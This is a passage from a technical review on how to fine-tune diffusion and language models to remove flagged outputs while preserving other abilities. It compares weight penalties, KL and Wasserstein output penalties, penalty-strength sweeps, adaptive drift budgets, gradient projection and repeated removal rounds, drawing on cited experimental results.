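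Two of them then took a different route. Panda, M S and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning in Diffusion models under Data Constraints*, drop θN and the repulsion and return to a pull towards the original. Their loss is

L = −(1 − γ) · (noise-prediction error on flagged images) + γ Σ (θi − μi)² / (2σi²)

The error's weight depends on the noise level. μi and σi² are the estimated mean and variance of parameter i in the original model, and γ, between 0 and 1, now sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty resembles EWC's, with 1/σi² in place of the Fisher information. Training needs only images of the kind to be removed, which in these experiments came from the training data.

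The first term has no minimum, and the penalty limited its effect only early in training. In a diffusion model of handwritten digits, one epoch removed 75 per cent of the 1s, with an FID of 14.4. After three epochs, 98 per cent were gone, but FID had risen to 56. After five, all of them were gone and FID was 219.

For comparison, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned the same model for one epoch on the training images without 1s, using no flagged images and no penalty. This removed 90 per cent of the 1s with an FID of 5.9, better on both counts than their own method after one epoch. They treat it as an ideal baseline, since their method is for people who don't have those images. But an operator who can generate and review samples can use the accepted ones instead, and this result and the hat experiment suggest that accepted images contribute more than any term based on distance between weights.

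*Compositional Concepts Erasing* (2026) instead measures separation inside the network. It compares the features that samples to keep and samples to remove produce in the middle layers of a U-Net, the network that predicts noise in many diffusion models. The two groups overlapped at the start of fine-tuning, began to separate by step 500 and formed distinct clusters by step 1,000. Features are closer to behaviour than weights are, because reordering or rescaling units can't separate groups of samples. But distinct clusters only show that the network processes the two groups differently, and it might still be able to generate both.

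*LEGATO* (2026) also removes a particular person's face by replacing it with another, in a generator that can show faces from several camera positions. A setting d controls how far the replacement face lies from the original. If d is too small, the replacement looks so much like the person that removal becomes difficult, and if d is too large, the replacement is distorted and the generator's other faces get worse. The researchers chose d = 30 after comparing the images and scores at several values.

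## Penalising changes in outputs, and which measure of drift predicts damage

An output penalty compares what the fine-tuned and original models produce, so reordering or rescaling a network's units doesn't change the penalty. Comparing the models on every possible output is impossible, so training has to estimate the penalty from samples, and those samples determine which behaviour the penalty protects.

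### Measuring drift in outputs

Language-model training commonly estimates KL(pθ‖p0) from text that the current model writes. The model samples answers y to prompts x, and the estimate is the average of

log pθ(y|x) − log p0(y|x)

If an answer has a log-probability of −40 under the current model and −43 under the original, it contributes 3 to the estimate. Other answers contribute negative numbers, so estimates from small samples are noisy.

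Another option is to match the original's predictions on ordinary prompts, as Yao and colleagues do with their KL term. Training compares the two models' next-token probabilities at each position in a fixed text, so it doesn't have to generate new text at every step. For diffusion models, the counterpart is the squared difference between the two models' noise predictions, which DUO's added penalty uses at pure noise.

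KL divergence is a poor measure of drift for generators with continuous outputs. Moving a bell curve sideways by 0.1 gives a divergence of 0.005 if its standard deviation is 1, but 50 if its standard deviation is 0.01. Between two GANs the divergence may be infinite, because each can produce only a low-dimensional set of images and the two sets may hardly overlap. The *Wasserstein distance* is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. It is 0.1 for both bell curves.

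The exact Wasserstein distance between two large image generators is out of reach, but GANs allow a simple upper bound. Feeding the same latent code z to both generators gives matched pairs of images. The quantity

average of ‖G(z) − G0(z)‖

can't be smaller than the Wasserstein distance, because moving each original image to its partner is one way of turning the first distribution into the second. Moon and colleagues' loss for faces that should stay the same has this form, though they apply it only to some of the codes.

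The Wasserstein distance also implies a different ideal result from rescaling. The closest hatless distribution comes from replacing each face with a hat with the nearest face without one. Ideally, that would be the same person bareheaded, which would keep the share of men the same. Whether it is depends on how one measures the distance between images. Comparing pixels can give a large distance when a picture shifts slightly and a small one when the expression changes.

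### The two directions of KL divergence

Suppose a model answers a question formally, casually or with nonsense. Fine-tuning could damage it by nearly eliminating the casual answers or by making nonsense common.

| Distribution | A | B | C | KL(new‖original) | KL(original‖new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 49% | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| Casual answers nearly lost | 98% | 1% | 1% | 0.62 | 1.57 |
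| Nonsense common | 25% | 24.5% | 50.5% | 1.64 | 0.65 |

The two directions of KL divergence rank the damage in opposite orders. KL(new‖original) averages over what the new model produces, so it heavily penalises outputs that used to be rare and lightly penalises the loss of outputs that have disappeared. KL(original‖new) averages over what the original produces, so it does the reverse.

KL(new‖original) penalises lost outputs only lightly, which helps with removing flagged outputs but can also let wanted ones disappear. In the four-type example, the ideal result had a KL(new‖original) of 0.105, the same as if the model had lost ten wanted abilities that each account for 1 per cent of outputs. KL(original‖new) would penalise those losses heavily, but it becomes infinite when flagged outputs are removed completely. It therefore makes sense to use KL(original‖new) on prompts where every kind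 of answer should survive. Prompts with flagged answers need KL(new‖original) or no penalty.

### Which prompts the penalty covers

A penalty on the flagged prompts restrains the removal itself, and it protects other prompts only through the weights they share. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, prove a bound on the damage to a given set of prompts. Let K be the average KL(original‖new) per token, measured on answers that the original model gives to those prompts. If the reward for an answer can vary by at most B, and answers have at most H tokens, then

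|change in average reward| ≤ B · √(H · K / 2)

For answers of up to 100 tokens that score 0 or 1, a K of 0.0002 guarantees that accuracy changes by at most 10 percentage points. A K of 0.02 guarantees nothing, because the bound is then 100 points. The guarantee covers only prompts like those used to measure K.

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL models, which take images as well as text, on five tasks in turn, including navigation and reading financial charts. They used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that scores each answer relative to others to the same prompt. In the four-billion-parameter model, a KL penalty on the current task's prompts raised final accuracy across the five tasks from 48.5 to 52.2 per cent. But the penalty did not consistently raise final accuracy across three model sizes, and it consistently made the models worse at learning new tasks.

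An operator who can sample only a limited range of ordinary prompts should probably concentrate on abilities that the model acquired late in training. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) compares four language models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Further fine-tuning on new documents lowered scores most on the benchmarks that post-training had improved most, mainly instruction following, mathematics and coding. The correlation between the earlier gain and the later loss was 0.83 to 0.98 in three models and 0.56 in the fourth.

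### Tracing bad answers to their training data

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, apply the KL penalty only to prompts that the model already answers well. They start from a language model tuned against a reward model trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The language model answers 500 new prompts, and a second reward model scores the answers. People judged a sample of 50 to set the threshold for an unsatisfactory score. Between 24 and 29 per cent of the answers fell below it.

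The method then has three steps:

1. Find the training comparisons behind each unsatisfactory answer. Just before its last layer, the reward model represents a prompt and answer as a list of numbers, φ(x, y). For each training comparison, the method subtracts the rejected answer's list from the preferred one's. It collects the comparisons closest to the unsatisfactory answer, adding one at a time until a weighted average of them reproduces φ(x, y), or comes as close as any such average can.
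2. Unlearn those comparisons by training the reward model to make them less likely.
3. Fine-tune the language model to maximise

average of r_u(x, y) over unsatisfactory prompts − β · average of KL(pθ‖p0) over satisfactory prompts

Here r_u is the reward model after unlearning, and p0 is the language model before this fine-tuning.

In one example, a user wanted to look professional at a coffee-shop interview, and the model suggested leggings and a loose T-shirt. The method traced this to a training comparison in which the preferred answer recommended leggings to someone who had asked about casual trousers. The advice was reasonable there, so deleting the comparison and retraining could make answers to other questions worse. Liu and colleagues avoid this by using the altered reward only on the unsatisfactory prompts.

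Each answer led to only a few comparisons, and the method unlearned just over 2 per cent of the reward model's training data. The researchers tested it on two dialogue models and two summarising models of 1.3 to 7 billion parameters, each already tuned with one of two reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and ReMax. On unseen prompts, GPT-4 had preferred the tuned models to their supervised starting points 67 to 71 per cent of the time. After the new method was applied, that rose to 72 to 80 per cent, and all eight combinations improved.

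The table shows the effect of removing the KL term. It gives the range, across the eight combinations, of how often GPT-4 preferred the new model's answer to the original model's.

| | Unsatisfactory prompts | All 500 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With the KL term | 73–81% | 69–75% |
| Without it | 84–92% | 32–46% |

These results imply that, for the smallest model tuned with PPO, the new answers won on about 67 per cent of the satisfactory prompts with the KL term and about 20 per cent without it. Liu and colleagues suspect that their method slightly degrades satisfactory answers, but the 67 per cent win rate suggests that it improved them.

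The ablation is good evidence for penalising drift on the prompts one wants to protect. The evidence for tracing is weaker, because a training comparison can resemble a bad answer without having caused it, and the new model also had extra training on the prompts it had answered badly. Unlearning the same number of randomly chosen comparisons would be a stricter test.

### *RL's Razor*

If damage tracks distance between outputs, measuring that distance during training could give early warning. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) claim in *RL's Razor* that damage does track this distance, and that measuring it requires only the new task's prompts. They compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains on supplied answers. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct to do mathematics, answer chemistry questions and use software tools, and trained OpenVLA 7B, a robot-control model,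 to pick up a can. They then tested the models on other tasks. When the two methods did equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning caused less forgetting, even without a KL penalty.

According to their *empirical forgetting law*, KL(original‖new) on the new task's prompts predicts how much a model forgets, whichever method trained it. Comparing this with other predictors required hundreds of training runs, so they used a small network with about half a million weights. They first trained it to classify pictures of clothes and to label handwritten digits as odd or even, counting any digit of the same parity as a correct label. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothes.

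For each measure of drift, the table gives R², the share of the variation in forgetting that a quadratic curve explains.

| Measure of drift | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(original‖new) on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL(new‖original) on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation between outputs | 0.80 |
| Squared distance between output probabilities | 0.56 |
| Sum of absolute weight changes | 0.34 |
| Fisher-weighted squared weight changes | 0.58 |
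| Spectral norm of weight changes | 0.58 |
| Absolute change in hidden activations | 0.52 |
| Squared change in hidden activations | 0.55 |

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. The spectral norm of a change in a weight matrix is the largest factor by which that change can stretch an input.

The Fisher-weighted result counts particularly against weight distance as a predictor of forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues computed the Fisher information on clothes, the task at risk of being forgotten, yet the weighted distance predicted forgetting much less well than KL divergence on digits did. Either the weights had moved too far for the Fisher approximation to hold, or the calculation left out important interactions between weights.

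However, the R² of 0.96 applies only to this small network; in the language-model experiments it was 0.71. The comparison with weight changes also comes only from the small network. The network's design may have raised its R², because clothes and digits share the same ten outputs. In one supervised version, every even digit is labelled 0 and every odd digit 1, so training suppresses the other eight outputs on digits and may well suppress them on clothes too. KL(original‖new) on the new task rises sharply when outputs that the original used become unlikely, so here it may be measuring the cause of the forgetting almost directly.

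To go beyond correlation, Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct labels would keep the digit classifier closest to the original in KL divergence, then used them for supervised training. This caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The result suggests that reinforcement learning forgets less because it stays close to the original, and that supervised training can do as well with suitable answers.

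They also give a reason why reinforcement learning stays close. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, each update moves the model towards its current distribution with the wrong answers removed and the rest rescaled. Under idealised conditions, training ends at the error-free distribution closest to the original in KL(new‖original). If we replace "correct" with "accepted", this is the ideal result for removing flagged outputs. Supervised training has no such tendency. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) models a network that assigns a share β of its probability to old behaviour and the rest to new. In the simplest case, where the two don't overlap, the loss for supervised training on new examples alone includes the term log[1/(1 − β)], which is lowest at β = 0, when none of the old behaviour remains.

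### Less regular results

In *Retaining by Doing* (2026, first released in October 2025), Chen, Razin and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. They measured KL(original‖new) in two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, after training on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles. The correlation between this KL and forgetting was 0.52, or an R² of only 0.27.

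| Model and new task | Training | KL(original‖new) | Points lost on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, instructions | Own correct answers | 52.4 | 6.9 |
| Llama, instructions | Larger model's answers | 61.1 | 26.2 |
| Llama, general knowledge | Own correct answers | 39.3 | 34.6 |
| Llama, general knowledge | Larger model's answers | 48.4 | 28.9 |
| Llama, arithmetic | GRPO | 70.6 | −0.6 |
| Qwen, general knowledge | Own correct answers | 3.0 | 14.0 |
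| Qwen, general knowledge | GRPO | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Llama trained on arithmetic with GRPO had a divergence of 70.6 and lost nothing, while Qwen trained on general knowledge lost 14 points at a divergence of 3. This mismatch may arise partly because the divergences appear to be totals over whole answers, which would make them higher for long answers. The arithmetic runs had by far the largest divergences, so they dominate the correlation. Taking the logarithm of the divergence reduces their influence but only raises the correlation over all 18 results to about 0.62.

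Within each model and task, GRPO had the lowest KL divergence and the least forgetting. The disagreement with *RL's Razor* is therefore about whether KL divergence predicts the amount of forgetting across tasks. An operator could reasonably use KL divergence to compare two runs on the same prompts, but there is no fixed value above which a model is damaged.

Chen and colleagues attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning to *on-policy data*, meaning answers that the model produces as it trains. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except in instruction-tuned Llama models. Supervised fine-tuning on the original model's own correct answers still caused severe forgetting, but forgetting was mild or absent when the current model generated new answers at the start of each pass through the prompts. An operator training a model away from flagged outputs could likewise draw new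 samples from the current model during training, instead of relying entirely on outputs from the original.

*Updating Parametric Knowledge* also tested the forgetting law, on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The models learned from invented news stories or biomedical articles, and the researchers compared KL divergence on the training text with losses in instruction following and mathematics. All four correlations were positive for the news stories (0.22 to 0.54), but three of the four were negative for the biomedical articles (−0.40 to −0.55). Each correlation rests on only six models and would have to exceed about 0.81 in magnitude to be statistically significant, so the results neither confirm nor refute the law. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) assumes the law in a proof about forgetting, so the proof adds no evidence for it.

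Luo and colleagues' own method is a weight penalty, *Continual Policy Optimization* (CPO). After each task, CPO selects the weights that moved most in each weight matrix, and it penalises movement in those weights during later tasks. The argument is that large movements tend to mark weights with high Fisher information. In the four-billion-parameter model, the results were:

| Method | Final accuracy over five tasks |
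|---|---|
| GSPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, with no weight penalty | 55.9% |
| Absolute penalty on randomly chosen weights | 56.2% |
| Squared penalty on the weights that moved most | 57.4% |
| Absolute penalty on the weights that moved most (CPO) | 67.3% |

So a weight penalty can work well if it covers the right weights and has the right shape. Luo and colleagues suggest that a squared penalty allows many small changes, which add up. CPO kept KL divergence on earlier tasks' prompts much lower than GSPO did. This fits their view that drift on those prompts causes forgetting and that the weight penalty limits this drift with little computation. Their main comparison doesn't include a KL penalty on earlier prompts, so it can't show whether that would prevent more forgetting than the weight penalty.

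With CPO, the average score over 11 outside benchmarks rose from 59.5 to 64.3 per cent, but accuracy on questions about real-world photographs fell from 68.2 to 49.4 per cent. Using CPO also requires knowing how the weights moved during earlier training, which a developer can work out from old checkpoints but an operator can't work out from the finished model alone.

### Applying the results to removal

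All these experiments taught models new tasks, so applying their results to the removal of flagged outputs is an inference. The forgetting law fits removal poorly in one respect. Suppose a flagged answer has a probability of 0.9 on some prompt. Cutting this to one in a thousand and rescaling the other answers gives a KL(original‖new) of 5.9 on that prompt. Cutting it to one in a million gives 12.1. The further cut roughly doubles the divergence, but it barely changes the model's behaviour and removes nothing worth keeping.

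KL divergence on flagged prompts therefore measures the intended change and the damage together. Divergence on accepted answers to other prompts is a better warning sign, and Luo and colleagues' bound supports using it because the bound doesn't depend on why the model changed. The case against plain weight distance probably applies here too, since it rests not only on Shenfeld and colleagues' experiment with a small network but also on the facts that swapping hidden units can leave a model's outputs unchanged and that changing a single weight can ruin a model.

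### Choosing a penalty in practice

An output penalty and a squared weight penalty both need a copy of the original weights, which takes 14 gigabytes for a model with seven billion weights at two bytes each. EWC needs another 14 gigabytes for the Fisher values if it stores them at the same precision. A weight penalty's copy can stay in slower memory, because training reads it only once per step, whereas an output penalty has to run its copy as the reference.

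An operator can use an output penalty without keeping a second model loaded in two cases. If the fine-tuning uses low-rank adapters, switching them off restores the original model. If the penalty is computed on fixed text, the operator can store the original model's predictions in advance. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, full predictions for a million tokens of text would take about 256 gigabytes, but storing only the 50 most likely tokens at each position takes about 300 megabytes.

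Weight penalties take much less computing time than output penalties. Running a language model takes roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, and training takes roughly six. An output penalty on 1,000 tokens of ordinary text therefore adds about 8,000 operations per weight to each training step, or 6,000 if the original model's predictions are already stored, while a weight penalty adds only a few. Output penalties on newly sampled text take even longer, because the model has to generate the text one token at a time.

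Output penalties need suitable prompts throughout training, EWC needs sampled outputs once, and a plain squared penalty needs neither. The difference matters most for behaviour that nobody thought to sample. If all the ordinary prompts are in English, an output penalty protects the model's Welsh only through weights that both languages use. Similarly, if all the samples for EWC are in English, weights that matter only for Welsh have Fisher values near zero, so EWC lets them move freely. A plain squared penalty restrains these weights, but also restrains the weights that removal needs to change.

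Restricting changes to the weights, as low-rank adapters do, can preserve a model's existing abilities better than a KL penalty, but the model may learn less from the new data. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge*, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 49.9 per cent on mathematics before training on the invented news. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced this to 24.5, fine-tuning with a KL penalty to 27.6 and low-rank adapters to 43.5. But the model with adapters answered 35.6 per cent of questions about the news correctly, compared with 40.1 per cent for the model trained with a KL penalty.

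For a language model, a reasonable starting point is to penalise KL(original‖new) on a broad set of ordinary prompts, and to add low-rank adapters or a weak squared penalty to guard against changes those prompts miss. For an image generator, matching the original model's outputs from the same latent codes or noisy images can replace the KL term. None of these experiments tested such a combination for removing flagged outputs, so an operator should compare it with the output penalty alone.

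## Setting the strength of the penalty and handling repeated rounds of feedback

Operators have to find a suitable strength by experiment, whichever penalty they choose. Strengths from other people's experiments are a poor guide because they depend on the units of the removal loss and of the distance. They range from a β of 0.1 for some language models to a λ of 500 million for Tiwary and colleagues' weight penalty.

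### Sweeping the penalty strength

1. Before training, decide the largest acceptable loss on other behaviour, such as 4 points on the average of some ordinary tests.
2. Train one model at each of several strengths, a factor of ten apart, with the same data and the same number of steps.
3. Measure removal and preservation for each model on prompts that played no part in training, and plot one against the other.
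4. Discard any setting that another setting beats on both measures. The remaining settings form the *Pareto front*, which Patel and colleagues also use to compare removal methods.
5. From the front, choose the setting that removes the most without exceeding the acceptable loss.

The numbers in this table are invented to show how the procedure works.

| λ | Flagged outputs removed | Points lost on other tests |
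|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 96% | 21 |
| 0.1 | 98% | 9 |
| 1 | 95% | 3 |
| 10 | 80% | 1 |
| 100 | 30% | 0.5 |

The setting λ = 0.01 can be ruled out because λ = 0.1 removes more and loses less. The other four settings are on the Pareto front. If the operator accepts a loss of at most 4 points, λ = 1 is the best of these. The operator could then try λ = 0.3, which might remove slightly more and still stay within the limit.

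Very weak penalties are worth including in the sweep, even though they may look pointless. In Selective Amnesia, the weakest penalty removed the least, and someone who tried only that setting might have concluded that the method didn't work. Repeating the best two or three settings with different random seeds shows whether the gaps between them are larger than chance would produce. Checkpoints saved during each run add points to the plot without extra training.

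### Fixing a drift budget

Another approach is to fix how far the model may drift and adjust the penalty during training to match. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, did this in some experiments because runs with the same β but different seeds sometimes ended with quite different values of KL(new‖original). Their controller compares the current divergence with a target and updates β:

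e = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

β ← β · (1 + 0.1e)

Suppose the target KL divergence is 8 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). At a divergence of 12, the error is 0.5, which the limit reduces to 0.2, so β rises by 2 per cent. At a divergence of 7, the error is −0.125, so β falls by 1.25 per cent. Doubling β takes at least 35 updates, so one noisy estimate does little harm.

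Ziegler and colleagues tested a target divergence of 8 nats with five seeds. A small version of GPT-2 wrote 24-token continuations of book passages, and a classifier scored how positive they were. The task let them work out the best reward attainable at each divergence. Letting the model drift further from the original earned more reward but made the text less natural. Setting a divergence budget therefore involves the same trade-off as setting λ, but a budget is easier to compare between runs.

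Removing flagged outputs completely requires a minimum KL budget. If they make up a share s of the original model's outputs, KL(new‖original) must be at least −log(1 − s), which is the divergence of the ideal result. This minimum is 0.105 nats when a tenth of the outputs are flagged and 0.69 nats when half are. A budget of 8 nats is far looser, since a model could meet it while keeping only about a three-thousandth of the original distribution.

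A loose drift budget is risky with this controller, which lowers β whenever drift is below the budget. If removal needs 0.105 nats of drift and the budget is 8, β can fall until the penalty has almost no effect. A safer controller would raise β when drift exceeds the budget but never let β fall below its starting value.

A divergence budget can also serve as a cutoff for rejecting finished runs. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) used adaptive control with starting coefficients between 0.2 and 0.4 and discarded any run that ended above 20 nats. It reports that larger divergences tended to occur with repetitive text that exploited the reward.

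Adaptive coefficients have since become less common. In *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training, Lambert says that practitioners have returned to a small fixed β, and that many recipes for reasoning models use no KL penalty at all. The training library TRL has deleted its adaptive controller, although PyTorch still offers one, *AdaptiveKLController*. When Lambert and his colleagues trained a model to work in a computer terminal, a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero.

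This trend is a weak argument for dropping the penalty when removing flagged outputs. Lambert notes that rewards a program can verify, such as whether a sum is correct, are much less prone to over-optimisation than learned reward models. Flags from people, or from classifiers trained on those flags, are closer to learned reward models.

### Varying the penalty from sample to sample

*Adaptive Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization for Fine-tuning Generative Models* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives each sample its own penalty strength, β0 − A. β0 is a baseline, and A is the sample's *advantage*, roughly its reward minus the average reward for the same prompt, clipped to a fixed range. The penalty is weaker on good samples and stronger on poor ones.

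They applied this method, ADRPO, to Stable Diffusion 3, a flow-matching model. Such models are close relatives of diffusion models, and they predict a velocity v that carries noise towards an image. For one sample, the loss is

A · ‖v − u‖² + (β0 − A) · ‖v − v0‖²

where u is the velocity that leads to the sample and v0 is the original model's prediction. Fan and colleagues set β0 to 1 and clipped A to between −1 and 1, so the penalty strength runs from 0 to 2.

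The two coefficients always add up to β0. If the model could choose v freely for each sample, the loss would therefore always have a minimum, at

v = v0 + (A/β0)(u − v0)

The model learns to produce the sample when A = 1, keeps its original prediction when A = 0, and moves away from the sample by a limited amount when A = −1. With a fixed penalty of 1, the squared terms would cancel at A = −1 and the push away would have no limit. The limited push makes the rule attractive for removal, because flagged samples would have negative advantages.

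The reward for the image model was the CLIP score for how well its pictures matched the prompt. Diversity was the average distance between CLIP's representations of the pictures.

| Model | CLIP score | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion 3 | 29.27 | 5.08 |
| DPO | 31.30 | 4.78 |
| Reward-weighted training with a fixed penalty | 31.42 | 3.86 |
| ADRPO | 32.97 | 5.13 |

The standard errors are about 0.4 to 0.5, so ADRPO and DPO have similar diversity, while the fixed-penalty method lost a good deal of diversity. But the fixed-penalty method also uses a different reward term, which can give a bad sample less weight but can't push the model away from it. ADRPO's reward term can, which may explain some of its advantage.

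The comparison is better controlled for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that answers questions about audio, because both runs used GRPO and differed only in the penalty. Accuracy was 68.6 per cent before training, 74.2 with a fixed β of 0.04 and 76.0 with ADRPO's adaptive β. Halving the clipping range gave 76.1, and doubling it gave 75.7. ADRPO also earned more reward than GRPO on two language models with about half a billion parameters. These results cover only the trained task, so they don't show whether unrelated abilities survived.

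The rule has two drawbacks for removing flagged outputs. It relaxes the penalty on the samples with the highest reward, so if flattery raises the reward, flattering answers get the weakest penalty. In a language model, the stronger KL penalty on a flagged answer can also pull its probability back towards the original value, making the answer harder to remove.

*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a similar method for DPO, which raises or lowers β for individual preference pairs and then uses the batch's average β as the next baseline.

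### Restrictions that act like penalties

Low-rank adapters limit the rank of the change that training can make to a weight matrix, but not its size. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 32 has 262,144 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. Deleting one critical weight ended all meaningful output from Llama-7B, and that deletion is a rank-one change, so even the smallest adapter could make it. The evidence that adapters preserve abilities, such as the mathematics scores in *Updating Parametric Knowledge*, therefore shows only what training with adapters tends to do.

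Training only some layers can prevent damage to similar concepts but also make removal shallower. Both effects occurred when Heng and Soh removed Angelina Jolie from a model's outputs by training only the layers where the prompt enters. Park and colleagues did not train those layers, to avoid shallow removal.

Another option is to train only selected weights. *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Lee, Mai and colleagues, 2025) tested a method that scores each weight by the absolute value of the weight times its gradient on the removal loss, then trains only the highest-scoring few per cent. Like EWC's penalty, this score doesn't change when a ReLU unit is rescaled. In the paper's experiments with repeated removals, restricting training this way helped the model retain other concepts.

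An operator can also move the finished model part of the way back, to

θ0 + a(θ − θ0)

with a between 0 and 1. For a single weight with a parabolic loss, this has the same effect as a squared penalty. The earlier optimum with curvature h and penalty strength λ corresponds to a = h/(h + λ), which is halfway back when h and λ are equal. With many weights, the two differ. A squared penalty holds back most strongly the weights with the least curvature in the removal loss, whereas interpolation reduces every change by the same fraction.

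Interpolation needs no further training, but its effect on removal is abrupt. Lee and colleagues found that a classifier recognised the unwanted concept in nearly every image over a wide range of a, then in almost none once a passed a threshold that varied by concept. If the threshold is 0.6, setting a to 0.7 reduces the change in the weights by 30 per cent and keeps the concept removed, but setting it to 0.5 brings the concept back. An operator could find the threshold to within about 0.03 by halving the interval five times. Staying some way above it would be safer, since other prompts may have higher thresholds. Retention also changed abruptly in these tests, so the operator should measure it at each value of a instead of assuming that a smaller change in the weights preserves more.

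### Removing conflict between gradients

Removal and retention conflict when a training step that improves one makes the other worse. Let g_f be the gradient of the removal loss and g_r the gradient of a retention loss, such as the error on accepted outputs. They conflict if their dot product is negative. *Gradient projection* subtracts the conflicting part, using the formula in *Learning to Unlearn for Robust Machine Unlearning* (2024):

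g_f′ = g_f − [(g_f · g_r) / ‖g_r‖²] g_r

In a model with two weights, g_f might be (2, −4) and g_r might be (3, 4). Their dot product is 6 − 16 = −10, and ‖g_r‖² is 25. The conflicting part of g_f is (−10/25) × (3, 4) = (−1.2, −1.6), and subtracting it leaves g_f′ = (3.2, −2.4). This is at right angles to g_r, since 3.2 × 3 − 2.4 × 4 = 0.

| Step with learning rate 0.01 | Change in removal loss | Change in retention loss |
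|---|---|---|
| Along −g_f | −0.20 | +0.10 |
| Along −g_f′ | −0.16 | 0 |

Projection keeps four-fifths of the progress on removal and, to a first approximation, does not harm retention. The approximation gets worse with larger steps, and projection protects only the examples used to compute g_r. If the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, projection reduces the removal step to zero.

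Patel and Qiu (2025), in *Learning to Unlearn while Retaining*, look for weights where the gradients conflict less in the first place. At each step, their method takes a small trial step on the retention loss and measures the removal loss there. It then updates the original weights to minimise

L_r(θ) + L_f(θ − α∇L_r(θ))

where L_r and L_f are the retention and removal losses and α is the size of the trial step. The second term is high if retention training would bring the unwanted outputs back. For small α, it is approximately

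L_f(θ) − α ∇L_f(θ) · ∇L_r(θ)

Minimising this favours a larger dot product between the gradients. In the two-weight example with α = 0.01, the conflict adds 0.1 to the loss, which pushes training toward weights where the gradients agree better.

Patel and Qiu removed one class from a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10. FID covers the remaining classes.

| Method | Images no longer recognised as the class | FID |
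|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the class | 100% | 11.69 |
| ESD | 91.2% | 12.68 |
| Selective Amnesia | 85.8% | 9.08 |
| SalUn, which selects the weights to update | 100% | 11.25 |
| Patel and Qiu | 100% | 9.76 |

They also removed ten kinds of object from Stable Diffusion, one at a time. Removal averaged 99.96 per cent with an FID of 0.98, compared with 99.82 per cent and 1.22 for SalUn. The difference in FID is less convincing than the averages suggest, because SalUn had the better FID for five of the ten objects and the tench alone accounted for nearly three-quarters of the gap. After they removed nudity, a detector found no exposed body parts other than feet in images generated from the I2P prompts.

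In tests on image classifiers, Patel and Qiu found that α = 0.01 worked best. Larger values made training unstable, and very small ones gave much the same result as adding the two losses. Their method usually came closest to a retrained classifier, but SalUn came closer when the task was to forget half of CIFAR-10. They report that their method used less time and memory than a rival method with explicit projection. An operator without the training data could compute the retention loss on accepted outputs instead, though these experiments didn't test that.

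### Repeated rounds of feedback

Users will keep flagging outputs after the first fine-tuning. If each round can move the weights up to a distance d from the previous model, ten rounds can move them up to 10d from the original. They move that far only if every round goes in the same direction. Ten moves of length d at right angles to each other would leave the weights about 3.2d away. Limiting every round to a distance d from the original model instead keeps the total within d, but may make later requests impossible to meet.

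Output budgets have the same problem. Suppose each round flags a tenth of what the current model produces and removes it perfectly. Each round then adds 0.105 nats to KL(new‖original). After ten rounds the total is 1.05 nats, and 35 per cent of the original distribution is left. A fixed limit of 0.5 nats from the original would allow only four rounds. The budget therefore has to grow with the total share of the original's outputs that people have flagged.

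A penalty that keeps outputs close to the original model's would also push the model back toward outputs that earlier rounds removed, unless the operator excludes all outputs flagged so far from the samples used to compute the penalty.

Lee and colleagues tested repeated removal on a version of Stable Diffusion that could reliably draw 60 artistic styles and 20 kinds of object. They removed 12 styles or 12 objects in turn, starting each round from the previous round's model. Their main removal method, Concept Ablation, trains the model to answer an unwanted prompt with something harmless. After each round, they used classifiers to check the removed concepts and a fixed set of other styles and objects.

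The removed concepts stayed removed, but the model quickly lost other concepts too. After 12 rounds, it could no longer generate meaningful images. Removing the same concepts together, in a single run from the original weights, preserved the remaining concepts much better. A newer method designed for removing several concepts also broke down when it removed them one after another, though it performed better at first. Removing six celebrities one after another caused the same problem, both with Concept Ablation and with ESD on the larger model SDXL.

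Lee and colleagues blame accumulated movement of the weights. The weights' distance from the original grew sharply over successive rounds but stayed nearly constant when all the concepts were removed together. This difference remained when both approaches had taken 2,100 steps to remove six concepts, so longer training doesn't explain it.

They support this explanation with a bound on the change in the retention loss L, where Δ is the total change in the weights and H is the matrix of curvatures:

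|change in L| ≤ ‖∇L‖ · ‖Δ‖ + ½ ‖H‖ · ‖Δ‖²

To second order, this shows that a short enough move is safe. It doesn't show that a long move is harmful, because changing weights that barely affect the outputs also lengthens Δ. Lee and colleagues estimated the curvature by moving the weights in random directions and found that it was tiny near the original. But ‖H‖ is the curvature in the most curved direction, and with many millions of weights, a random direction will almost always miss it. Their evidence that drift matters comes mainly from experiments in which methods that reduced drift also improved retention.

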